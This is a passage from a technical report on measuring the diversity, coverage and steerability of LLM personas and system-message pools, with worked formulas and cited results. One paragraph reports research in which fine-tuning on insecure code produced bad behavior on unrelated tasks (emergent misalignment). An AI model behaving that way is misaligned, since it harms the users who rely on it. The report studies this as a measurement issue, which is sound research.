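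Pairwise coverage is therefore most useful for finding gaps. Random profiles cover every pair easily, so a generated pool of thousands that misses some has a serious gap, for instance because the generator never combines bluntness with caution. Developers can also count triples. Ten axes have 3,240 triples of levels, and 400 random profiles would almost certainly cover them all, so a large pool should not miss many.

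### Measures for continuous positions

Questionnaire averages are positions on a continuous scale, and dividing them into levels throws information away. Several measures use the positions directly.

The convex hull of a pool is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its members. With two axes, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A larger hull volume means the pool extends further in more directions.

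The largest empty region, which Paglieri and colleagues call dispersion, is the biggest ball in the space with no pool member inside it:

> largest empty radius = the greatest distance from any point in the space to its closest pool member

Coverage is better when the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest member is smaller. A program can estimate this distance by drawing thousands of random points and finding the one whose nearest member is furthest away. The same points can be used to estimate coverage within a radius, which is the share of points that have a member within a fixed distance.

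Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses so that customers have one nearby. It averages over a set of reference points:

> facility location = average over reference points of (similarity to the closest pool member)

Some versions use the sum instead of the average. If distance replaces similarity, lower scores are better. The table below uses the distance version, with every point in the space as a reference point, to compare three tiny pools in a square with sides of length 1.

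| Pool | Hull volume | Largest empty radius | Covered within 0.354 | Mean distance to closest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One persona in the center | 0 | 0.71 | 39% | 0.38 |
| Four personas, one in each corner | 1 | 0.71 | 39% | 0.38 |
| Four personas, one in the middle of each quarter | 0.25 | 0.35 | 100% | 0.19 |

Hull volume gives the four corner personas a perfect score, although none of them has moderate views. Adding 10,000 moderate personas would not change the score. By the other measures, the corner personas cover the square no better than a single persona in the center. The third pool scores best on those measures, but its hull fills only a quarter of the square because it has no extreme personas. A developer who wants to know how a model treats extreme users would still choose the corner personas.

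The largest empty radius depends only on the largest gap, so a pool with one gap scores the same as a pool with a hundred gaps of that size. That gap may also lie where no real person would be. Coverage within a radius depends on the radius chosen, and a large enough radius makes any pool look complete.

Facility location is an average, so it can stay high even when the pool misses a small group. Suppose 95 of 100 reference people have an exact counterpart in the pool, and the other five have a similarity of only 0.2 to their closest member. The score is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96, even though the pool has nobody like those five. Near-copies don't lower the score either, so a separate measure of repetition is also needed.

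### Coverage of a human reference set

Instead of covering everything conceivable, a developer can ask how much of the variation among real people a pool reaches. The usual measure comes from research on generated images. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, draw a ball around each real example, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbor. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated example:

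> nearest-neighbor coverage = reference points with a pool member inside their ball ÷ all reference points

For personas, each reference point is one person's questionnaire answers. The balls are small where many people give similar answers and large where few do, so the developer doesn't have to choose one radius for the whole space. An earlier measure drew the balls around the generated examples, so a few outliers had huge balls and made the coverage look better than it was. Drawing them around real examples avoids this.

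A perfect pool does not usually score 100%. Suppose the pool members come from exactly the same population as the reference people. A reference person goes uncovered only if their k nearest neighbors, among everyone in both sets, are all other reference people. With N reference people and M pool members, Naeem and colleagues show that

> expected coverage = 1 − [(N − 1) × … × (N − k)] ÷ [(M + N − 1) × … × (M + N − k)]

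If both sets are large, equal in size and drawn from the same population, the expected coverage is close to 1 − 1/2^k, which is 96.9% for k = 5 but only 50% for k = 1. Unequal sizes matter even more. With k = 5, a sample of 100 real people would be expected to cover only 38% of 1,000 others. A developer should therefore report k and both sizes, and preferably also the score of a fresh human sample as large as the pool. A pool can score higher than that sample if its members are more evenly spread, because fewer of them cover only people whom other members already cover.

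The measure can also give a high score to a pool with very little variety. In an illustration from their study of persona collapse, Xiao and colleagues drew a thin line of points through a cloud of human data points, and the line scored 0.89. A persona's position on such a line determines all its traits, so the pool lacks most of the independent variation found among people. Interpreting coverage therefore also requires an estimate of how many dimensions the pool varies in.

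The coverage score also does not always change when a pool becomes more varied. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports a test in which the generated set grew steadily more diverse while coverage stayed at exactly 1. Past a certain point, the generated examples fell outside all the balls and coverage dropped to 0.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six diversity measures of this general type through a series of simple tests with known answers. Nearest-neighbor coverage failed nine of the 14 tests of whether it measures what it should. In the failure that matters most for value profiles, two sets were identical on many axes and completely different on one. All six measures missed the difference because the distances on the other axes obscured the distance on that one. A pool could therefore resemble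 real people on nine values, contain nobody who cares about the tenth, and still score well. Because the axes of a value space have names, a developer can check for this by comparing the pool and the reference set on each axis separately, which is much harder with an embedding.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can establish whether a generated set is good in absolute terms. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) tries to fix this by calibrating the score. For example, a chest X-ray generator that scores 0.03 on the revised coverage measure has coverage equivalent to that of a dataset in which only 3% of the samples are good. Calibration makes the score easier to interpret, but it doesn't correct for poorly chosen axes.

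*CADMA* (2026) points out that one generated example can lie in many balls at once. Suppose ten reference people form two tight groups of five, and a pool has nine personas in the middle of the first group and one in the middle of the second. With k = 4, all ten balls contain a persona, so the usual coverage is 100%. *CADMA* instead pairs reference points with generated examples one to one, so the first group gets five pairs and the second gets one, for a score of 60%. It counts the four unmatched people and the four surplus personas separately, so the developer can see that one group has too few personas and the other too many.

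In one experiment, *CADMA* used data with seven clusters and gradually moved generated points out of six of them into the seventh. It treated a steady fall in coverage from 1 to 1/7 as correct. The usual coverage was off by 0.204 on average, the calibrated version by 0.025 and one-to-one matching by 0.019. However, this standard treats a cluster with too few points as partly uncovered. If a developer only wants someone from every group, the usual coverage correctly stays high while each cluster still has a few points. One-to-one matching suits a developer who also wants the proportions to be right.

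### Persona Generators: optimizing for coverage

Paglieri and colleagues optimized for coverage as well as measuring it. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 50 questionnaires from short descriptions, with four established psychological questionnaires as examples. The topics range from software engineers' views of AI assistants to the morale of Greek soldiers at Troy. Most questionnaires have two or three axes. The team used 30 to improve the generators, 10 for validation and 10 for a final test.

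A generator receives the subject, the names of the axes and the number of personas wanted. It works in two stages. The first sets roughly where each persona stands on the axes, and the second expands each of these outlines into a full description. Gemma 3 27B writes all the text.

The team then let AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection, rewrite the generator's code for 500 rounds. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed changes, the new generator produced 25 personas for each questionnaire, and Gemma played the personas and answered the questions. The program cleared each persona's memory between questions so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. AlphaEvolve kept the generators that did best on any of six measures:

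- coverage within a radius
- convex hull volume
- smallest distance between two personas
- mean distance between personas
- largest empty radius
- divergence from an ideal, evenly spread set of points

Using six measures makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the weakness of one, such as hull volume's indifference to an empty middle.

The search began with three kinds of generator, and after about 100 rounds only one kind was left. It picks positions spread evenly over the axes, then has the language model describe a person at each one. The search eliminated the designs that let the model choose the positions. The descriptions also stopped including childhood memories and instead covered how the person thinks and acts. This is practical evidence that a program should choose the positions and the model should only write the descriptions.

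The best generators covered more than 80% of the space on the test questionnaires with 25 personas. The team also compared the methods with 100 personas per questionnaire:

| Method | Hull volume (higher is better) | Coverage (higher is better) | Largest empty radius (lower is better) | Divergence from even spread (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 0.68 | 0.59 | 2.15 | 26.8 |
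| Diversity prompting | 0.36 | 0.52 | 2.57 | 20.7 |
| Concordia generator | 0.16 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 27.9 |
| Nemotron personas | 0.08 | 0.31 | 3.05 | 35.6 |
| Name only | 0.04 | 0.23 | 3.32 | 41.2 |

The Concordia generator gives each persona a series of formative memories, and the last method supplies only a first name. The evolved generator led on most measures, but diversity prompting, a simpler baseline, came closer to an even spread. This is probably because the evolved personas are concentrated towards the extremes, which would also explain their large hull.

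Coverage fell from over 80% with 25 personas to 59% with 100 because the radius was smaller for the larger pool. Paglieri and colleagues set the radius so that an ideal set with the same number of points would cover 99% of the space, and this radius shrinks as points are added. Their coverage figures are therefore comparable between methods at one pool size but not between pool sizes.

The results on these questionnaires probably overstate how different the personas are. The generator receives the names of the axes beforehand, and some of the evolved personas state their own scores. One former electrician's description includes "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", so when Gemma plays him and rates statements about the threat from AGI, the description already contains the answer. One of the instructions for rewriting the code also called for opinions related to the axes, so that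 a questionnaire could measure them. Nemotron personas and bare names have no such advantage.

Gemma both writes and plays the personas, so over 500 rounds the search could settle on phrasing that makes Gemma vary its answers but might have less effect on another model. Having several other models play the finished personas would test this.

The generator had no access to the human answers, and its lead over Nemotron on them was only 11 points (62.9% against 51.5%, with another comparison method at 54.1%), compared with 28 in the table above. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure coverage of different spaces, but it fits the suspicion that access to the axes helped.

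Optimizing for coverage can also produce incoherent personas, and some of the instructions for rewriting the code called for internal contradictions. The models used to judge the personas' plausibility can detect an incoherent description, but they can't be used to determine whether anyone holds an unusual combination of views, or how many people do.

Finally, the team tested whether variety in questionnaire answers carries over to open-ended text. They had 25 personas each tell a joke to friends, and had pairs of personas argue for ten turns after a car crash. They then embedded the text, measured its similarity to the axes and computed four of the six measures. The evolved personas were more varied than the baselines on both tasks. Many of the baselines' jokes were about skeletons, atoms or a snail at a car dealership. The evolved personas repeated these themes less, and some of their jokes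 were dry or dark.

The transfer was only partial, however. During the search, questionnaire diversity rose steadily from one record-setting generator to the next, but diversity on the open-ended tasks showed no clear trend. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that either the embedding scores are too noisy or stated preferences are a poor guide to behavior. Both explanations are plausible, and until someone tests which is right, it would be unwise to treat a gain in questionnaire coverage as an equal gain in varied behavior.

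### Covering everything possible or matching a population

Paglieri and colleagues argue for covering everything possible mainly because of rare users. The developer of a mental health chatbot, for example, needs to know how it treats a distrustful user with severe symptoms, even if few users are like that. For products that don't exist yet, nobody knows what the users will be like, so there is no population to match. Where data do exist, they often come mostly from educated people in rich Western countries.

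Xiao and colleagues use human answers as their reference instead. They argue that real people occupy a limited part of the space of all value combinations, and that mapping the whole space is impractical. The number of cells in even a ten-axis grid supports the second point. Covering combinations that nobody holds also takes effort away from real users.

Paglieri and colleagues suggest cutting a covering pool down to match a population. This is possible in principle but can mean discarding most of the pool. If real users occupy 1% of the space and a pool of 10,000 profiles is spread evenly over all of it, only about 100 profiles are usable. The developer also needs good survey data to know which ones to keep. Matching on values does not guarantee a match on other attributes, such as age or occupation.

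The right coverage depends on what the developer wants to find out or teach. If the goal is to train a model to follow any reasonable instruction, or to find users it fails, the pool should include as many plausible combinations of values as possible, with rare ones well represented. If the goal is to estimate user satisfaction or predict survey results, the proportions in the pool have to match those in the population. Many personas in such a pool will have similar values. In Schwartz's research across 82 countries, most groups ranked values in a similar order on average.

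One set of tests can sometimes answer both kinds of question. Suppose a model satisfies 95% of requests for long and gentle answers but only 40% of requests for each of the other three combinations in Pool B. The plain average over the four is 54%, which reflects the model's poor performance on most of the combinations. If nine users in ten want long and gentle answers, the user-weighted average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%, a fair estimate of overall satisfaction. Tests using Pool A would give only the 95% figure. A developer with a covering pool can calculate both averages if each combination has enough test cases and the population's proportions are known.

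## Measuring whether behavior changes with the persona or system message

A pool of system messages that covers a whole value space is no use if a model gives the same answers whichever message it receives. The teacher model may ignore the messages, and training on its answers then teaches the trained model to ignore them too. The trained model may also ignore them even if the teacher doesn't. The same experiment can detect both problems.

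### Fixed requests, varied messages

The experiment changes the message and keeps everything else the same:

1. The developer chooses requests for which the values matter. "Is my business plan any good?" can get a gentle or a blunt answer, while "What is 7 × 8?" leaves little room for either.
2. The model answers every request under every message, and also under a default message, which serves as a baseline.
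3. The model repeats each combination several times, in a new conversation each time.
4. A judge (a person or another model) scores every answer on every axis of the value space, without seeing the message behind it.

Pool B should produce four clearly different answers to the question about the business plan. Pool A should produce four gentle, detailed ones, so low variation is the correct result for that pool.

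Step 3 takes a lot of compute, but a single answer per message can be badly misleading. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides the variation in model-written ideas among its sources. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variation in originality, and repeated sampling from one model with one prompt accounted for 11%. For fluency (the number of ideas), prompts accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. With one answer per prompt, most differences in fluency between prompts would be due to chance.

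Questionnaires make step 4 easy because numerical ratings don't need a judge. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) had 15 models play 100 personas from Persona Hub and rate 30 items about morality from 0 to 5. Each model rated every item ten times per persona, for a total of 30,000 ratings per model. The models saw one item at a time so that the order could not affect the ratings.

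### Separating the message's effect from chance

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in a score comes from differences between messages. Suppose the model gives k answers under each message. Then

> between = k × variance of the messages' average scores
>
> within = average variance of the scores under a single message
>
> ICC = (between − within) ÷ (between + (k − 1) × within)

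The ICC is 1 when all answers under the same message get the same score and different messages get different scores, and 0 when the scores of answers under the same message differ as much as those of answers under different messages.

The table shows invented bluntness scores from 0 to 10 for three models. Each model answered one request three times under each of three messages.

| Message asks for | Model that follows it | Model that does the opposite | Model that ignores it |
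|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle answers | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 5, 8 |
| Balanced answers | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 6, 6 |
| Blunt answers | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 7 |
| ICC | 0.79 | 0.79 | −0.50 |

For the model that follows the messages, the average scores are 3, 5 and 7. Their variance is 4, so "between" is 3 × 4 = 12. The variance under each message is 1, so the ICC is (12 − 1) ÷ (12 + 2 × 1) = 0.79. For the model that ignores the messages, all three averages are 5 and the ICC is negative. Negative values can occur in small samples and count as zero.

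Each model produced the same nine scores overall, so a diversity measure computed from the pooled scores would be the same for all three. With several requests, calculating the ICC for each request and averaging the results works best. Otherwise, differences between requests count as variation within a message and lower the ICC.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) asked GPT-5-mini 15 attitude questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.825, and the lowest was 0.645, for interest in politics. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained 92% of the variation in models' self-reports and 90% in observers' ratings. These high shares are unsurprising because the personas differed in how intensely they expressed what the scores measured.

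An ICC also depends on the pool and on the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). Adding a few extreme messages raises it even if the model treats the other messages exactly as before, and so does lowering the temperature. It is therefore a good idea to report the two kinds of variation separately, as Costa and colleagues do:

> susceptibility = standard deviation of the personas' average ratings, averaged over questions
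>
> robustness = 1 ÷ average standard deviation of one persona's repeated ratings

Robustness was about 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4, so repeated ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for the other two. Susceptibility ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 across the 15 models and had almost no correlation with robustness (−0.03). A model can therefore have a high ICC mainly because its repeated ratings are nearly identical, even if it responds to personas no more than other models do.

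Robustness depended almost entirely on which company made the model. Costa and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They may be right, but models from one company usually have similar pre-training data too, so pre-training could also explain the pattern.

### Changes that nobody requested

The ICC doesn't measure whether a model follows the messages, so in the example, the model that does the opposite has as high an ICC as the one that follows them. A developer therefore needs a separate measure of fidelity. When messages specify different levels of a trait, one option is the rank correlation between the specified level and the average score, which is 1 for the model that follows the messages and −1 for the one that does the opposite.

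A model can also make the requested change along with others that the message didn't request. If it becomes blunt whenever a message asks for brevity, its answers will vary on two axes even though the messages varied on only one. A diversity score would rise, and so might the ICC for bluntness. The judge should therefore score every axis, including those that a message doesn't mention.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured these side effects when models rewrote texts. It used fixed rules to score each text from 0 to 1 on four axes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request asked for changes on three of the axes, and the target was the set of scores the rewritten text should reach.

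> steering error = distance from the result to the target
>
> miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ requested distance
>
> orthogonality = movement at right angles to the requested direction ÷ total movement

Suppose a text scores 0.2 on both difficulty and formality, and a user asks for a rewrite with a difficulty of 0.8 and the same formality. The rewrite scores 0.5 on difficulty and 0.6 on formality. It falls 0.3 short on difficulty and drifts by 0.4 on formality, so the steering error is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Miscalibration is the shortfall divided by the requested change, 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. Orthogonality is the drift divided by the total distance the text moved, 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

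Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, at 0.718. At that value, a rewrite moves slightly further sideways than in the requested direction. Some of the sideways movement is on axes that the user wanted to change, because a rewrite that makes only one of three requested changes also moves in the wrong direction. But Chang and colleagues also found clear side effects. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B for harder text without mentioning formality, the text tended to become more formal. The model was also worse at requests that went against this tendency, such as harder but less formal text (a steering error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that went with it).

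In a simpler test with two axes, reinforcement learning cut the mean steering error of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.300 to 0.119 but did not reduce side effects, measured by mean orthogonality, which went from 0.147 to 0.160. Rewarding low orthogonality alone lowered it to 0.025 but raised miscalibration from 0.986 to 1.463. A model can avoid side effects by changing the text very little, and before training this one copied the source text in 13% of cases. A low side-effect score therefore indicates good steering only if the model also made the requested change.

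### How far a prompt can move a model

Prompt steerability is how far a prompt can move a model's behavior in a given direction. A simple measure in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) is the share of generated statements that GPT-4 judges to support the persona's stance. But a model that already favors that stance scores well without responding to the persona.

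Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, correct for this by measuring each model's baseline. They put one or more statements in the system message as principles to follow, such as a statement about the importance of treating people kindly. They then ask the model whether it would say various other statements about the same trait. In the positive direction,

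> steerability = (distance from baseline to maximum − distance from steered answers to maximum) ÷ distance from minimum to maximum

The maximum is a model that expresses the trait in every answer, and the minimum is one that never expresses it. The formula for the negative direction measures distances to the minimum instead. Miehling and colleagues compute distances between probability distributions, but percentages show how the index works. Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time by default, 95% under an agreeable message and 30% under a disagreeable one. Its steerability is (20 − 5) ÷ 100 = 0.15 towards agreeableness and (80 − 30) ÷ 100 = 0.50 away from it.

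The model's baseline left only 20 points of room in the agreeable direction, so 0.15 is three quarters of the possible score. Baselines can account for much of the difference between directions. With a single steering statement, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative one. IBM's Granite-7B-lab moved little in either direction, averaging 0.05 and 0.16.

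In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) add the scores for the two directions, so the maximum is 1. The five open-weight models they tested scored between 0.60 and 0.82 with one statement, and using five statements raised the range to between 0.85 and 0.93. Calculated the same way, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 0.78 with one statement and Granite-7B-lab scores 0.21.

These scores come from yes-or-no questions, and Miehling and colleagues caution that such answers only approximate what a model does in free text. A second test by Dong and colleagues shows that a model can readily agree with a persona's opinions but not act on the persona when that means being less helpful. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 0.92 for steerability with five statements. But when its system message told it to play a student who struggles with math, it still solved 91% of the problems, compared with 92.5%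 when it played a strong student.

Dong and colleagues got better results by amplifying the difference between the model's word predictions under the given system message and under a default one. At their strongest setting, the weak student solved only 11% of the problems, but the strong student's score also dropped, to 75.5%.

### When the persona represents real people

If a persona stands for a group of real people, their own answers are the natural test of fidelity. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a persona moves a model towards a group:

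> movement towards the group = distance(default answers, group's answers) − distance(persona answers, group's answers)

Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy. A model supports it in 50% of its default answers and in 90% of its answers as a member of the group. The model's support rose by 40 points, but it overshot the group's, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 30 and the result is 10 − 30 = −20. For an instruction such as "be blunt", there are no group answers to compare with, so a developer would need another measure, such as human ratings of bluntness.

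Fidelity can also look better than it is because some questions get high ratings from nearly everybody. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), GPT-4.1 received full personas of real study participants and predicted their answers. Its average answer to each of 133 questions correlated well with the human average (0.77). But its predictions explained only 4.4% of the variation that remained after subtracting each question's average from both sets of answers. A model that ignored the personas and gave everyone the typical answer could still get a high correlation, but it couldn't explain the remaining variation.

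The opposite problem is a model that follows the persona too closely. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from individual respondents to the European Social Survey, using 31 facts about each person, and compared the models' answers with those of the same people. On a common scale, the personas explained 2.4 times as much variance in GPT-5-mini's answers as in the human answers, and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Yet the models' answers correlated with the matching person's at only 0.26 and 0.28, while a regression trained on human answers reached 0.44 from the same facts. GPT-5-mini's answers were highly repeatable, with an ICC of 0.825, so a high ICC doesn't show that a model answers as the person would.

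The models relied heavily on whichever persona fact was closest in meaning to the question. For example, when GPT-5-mini was asked whether the government should reduce income differences, the importance a persona gave to equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in its answers. Among the real respondents, it accounted for 14%, and their country mattered more.

### *The Chameleon's Limit*: eight models on three tasks

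The measures so far concern one persona or message at a time, but Xiao and colleagues also looked at the shape of the whole population a model produces. They drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, occupation, religion, hobbies, and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five personality trait. They removed 856 contradictory combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, and kept 1,144.

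The eight models played each persona in turn, rating 44 statements about its personality, judging 131 moral scenarios, and writing three self-introductions. For the personality task, Xiao and colleagues also had answers from 2,058 people for comparison. The 44 ratings place each persona or person at a point in a space with one axis per statement.

One measure was nearest-neighbor coverage, the share of human respondents with a simulated persona close by. A second, the Hopkins statistic, detects clusters. It compares distances from randomly placed points with distances between personas:

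> H = sum of distances from random points to the closest persona ÷ (that sum + sum of distances from an equal number of sampled personas to their closest neighbor)

If personas are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and H is near 0.5. If they form tight clusters, each persona has a close neighbor while most random points fall in the gaps, so H approaches 1. For example, if the average distance to the nearest persona is 4 from the random points and 1 from the other personas, H = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. If personas lie on a regular grid, H moves towards 0.

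The third measure, local intrinsic dimension, estimates in how many independent directions the personas near a given persona vary. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to its k closest neighbors, from nearest to furthest, then

> local intrinsic dimension = −1 ÷ average of log(rᵢ ÷ rₖ), for i from 1 to k − 1

The formula relies on space growing faster with distance when there are more dimensions. Doubling the radius doubles the space on a line but multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions, where most neighbors therefore lie near the outer edge. Neighbors at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a dimension of about 1.3, while neighbors at 3.6, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give about 16.

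In the table, fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait levels in the personas and the trait scores from their answers. The trait gap is the difference between the average scores of "high" and "low" personas, measured in within-group standard deviations. The last four models have extra training for role-play.

| Model | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Dimension, personality | Dimension, moral scenarios | Fidelity | Trait gap | ICC, self-introductions |
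|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 41.8 | 0.92 | 7.8 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 15.1 | 0.81 | 4.2 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 32.3 | 0.92 | 7.7 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 31.7 | 0.94 | 13.7 | 0.34 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 45.3 | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.28 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 28.4 | 0.92 | 9.6 | 0.23 |
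| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 38.5 | 0.93 | 11.0 | 0.22 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 42.6 | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.17 |

Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. A fresh sample of 1,144 people would be expected to score only about 0.89 if k is 5, so Qwen3-4B's 0.80 is better than it looks. But its answers varied in only half as many dimensions as human answers. Every model except MiniMax-M2-Her gave answers that were more clustered than human answers and varied in far fewer dimensions.

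Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 added little coverage or dimension. Xiao and colleagues conclude that larger pools, such as Persona Hub, would not solve the problem, which seems right if the added personas are of the same kind. But all of their personas list the same 26 attributes in the same format, so the experiment doesn't test whether a different kind of description would help.

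Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a trait gap of more than 6 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with the typical gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people, and with a rule of thumb under which a gap of 2 is "huge". This comparison is too harsh, because those figures describe groups such as men and women, which aren't selected for being high or low on the trait itself. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4 standard deviations on the same measure. Gaps of 7.7 to 13.7 are still exaggerated, but by a factor of two or three. For a model that should follow system messages, the practical risk is that it becomes as blunt as possible when told to be "a little blunter".

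The trait gaps fit the paper's description of a tradeoff between fidelity and diversity, but the coverage results don't. MiniMax-M2-Her had both the lowest fidelity and the lowest coverage, and Qwen3-32B had the highest fidelity and the second-highest coverage.

The self-introductions show why it helps to collect several answers from each persona. MiniMax-M2-Her's introductions had the highest dimension of any model (26.5), so they would score well on a diversity measure. But their ICC was 0.17, so about 83% of the variation was between introductions by the same persona. Qwen3-4B had the highest ICC (0.51), partly because its introductions followed a template.

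The ICC here averages seven style features, such as length, hedging and emotional words. A persona doesn't specify most of these, so a faithful model could vary them freely. A keyword search for five of the assigned attributes is a more direct test, and MiniMax-M2-Her did worst on it as well. Its introductions mentioned an average of 38% of the five attributes, compared with 69% for Qwen3-32B. Across all the models, 86% of introductions mentioned the persona's country but only 23% mentioned social class. The figure for gender was 89%, which is probably too high because one of the search terms for men, "he" followed by a space, also matches the end of "the".

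The models' rankings changed completely between tasks. Qwen3-4B's personas had the best coverage on personality but the lowest dimension on the moral scenarios. On 17 of the 131 scenarios, they all gave the same answer. CoSER-Llama-8B's personas clustered the most on personality but had the highest dimension on the moral scenarios. So a developer can't rely on a personality questionnaire to predict how varied a model's answers to ordinary requests will be.

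### Before and after persona fine-tuning

Two sets of models in the study can be compared before and after extra role-play training. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B trained further on literary characters. HER-32B is Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on personas and then trained with reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues trained CoSER-Qwen-32B themselves to approximate the stage between Qwen3-32B and HER-32B.

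Coverage on the personality task fell from 0.47 to 0.16 in the Llama pair. Along the Qwen pipeline, it fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after fine-tuning and to 0.38 after reinforcement learning. Fidelity dropped from 0.92 to 0.80 in the Llama pair and stayed between 0.92 and 0.94 in the Qwen models. Reinforcement learning made the answers more varied. The dimension rose from 4.6 to 6.8, and the effective number of answer options rose from 2.35 to 3.58, close to the human 3.69. The extra variety was evidently in response patterns unlike those of most human respondents. Because CoSER-Qwen-32B only approximates the intermediate stage, some of this change may come from differences in training data.

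The same training had different effects on the other tasks. On the moral scenarios, the effective number of answer options rose from 2.99 to 4.27 in the Llama pair and from 1.83 to 3.21 along the Qwen pipeline. This increase is hard to call an improvement. The persona's politics still explained almost none of the variation, and the ICC of the self-introductions fell in both cases, so the models may simply have become less consistent.

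CoSER-Llama-8B had the largest drop, but it mostly chose the middle option on the personality questionnaire, so the training may have damaged its ability to fill in questionnaires and not its ability to play different characters. A control from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) could help test this. They asked GPT-4o to look up numbers in a table, in the same format as their questionnaire but with no persona. Every version of the model got all 300 answers right, so a general failure to follow the format could not explain the changes they found.

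More variation between personas does not necessarily mean that a model has improved. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four models on computer code with security flaws, which is known to cause bad behavior on unrelated tasks. Susceptibility to personas rose by an average of 70%, mostly because the models gave more ratings at the ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. Robustness fell by 75%, and it fell by 60% even after training on secure code. A developer who measured only the spread between personas would have concluded that the harmful training made the models better at distinguishing personas.

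*The Chameleon's Limit* does not establish what causes the narrowing. It tested only models that had already had post-training, because base models, which have had only pre-training, don't reliably follow persona instructions. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions by having them continue human conversations. Base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the instruction-tuned models predicted their own far better. This suggests that post-training causes part of the narrowing, although continuing a conversation is a different skill from following a persona.

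The study also includes no general-purpose proprietary frontier models. Suchecki and Florès found a similar loss of dimensions in two smaller proprietary models. The models' answers to 15 questions varied in about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the matching people. The problem is therefore less likely to be limited to open-weight models, but the strongest models could still do better. The human answers also came only from the United States.

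The most important limitation for developers of value profiles and system messages is the type of training data. A novel shows how each character behaves in their own scenes, but it rarely shows how ten different characters would answer the same question. The Janus data, which has three system messages and three answers per request, directly trains a model to change its answer when the message changes. The drop in coverage after training on fictional characters is therefore a reason to run the same tests on a model like Janus, but only weak evidence of what the results would be.

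## Whether diversity scores predict how well a trained model performs

Developers want varied training data mainly because they expect it to produce a better model. Several teams have tested whether datasets with higher diversity scores produce better models, mostly with math problems, classification tasks and general chat.

### The test and what can distort it

The test has four steps:

1. Researchers build many training datasets of the same size and similar quality, some varied and some repetitive.
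2. They compute a diversity score for each dataset.
3. They train a fresh copy of the same model on each dataset and give all the copies the same benchmark tests.
4. They correlate the diversity scores with the benchmark results.

The correlation between diversity scores and benchmark results is only informative if the datasets differ in nothing else that affects performance. Suppose four datasets have diversity scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each point of diversity raises the benchmark result by one point. If the answers in all four are equally good, the results might be 51, 52, 53 and 54, a correlation of 1. Now suppose the answers get worse as diversity rises, which lowers the result by two points for each point of diversity. The results become 49, 48, 47 and 46, and the correlation is −1, even though diversity helps as much as before. If the datasets with higher scores happened to have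 better answers, even a useless diversity score could have a correlation of 1.

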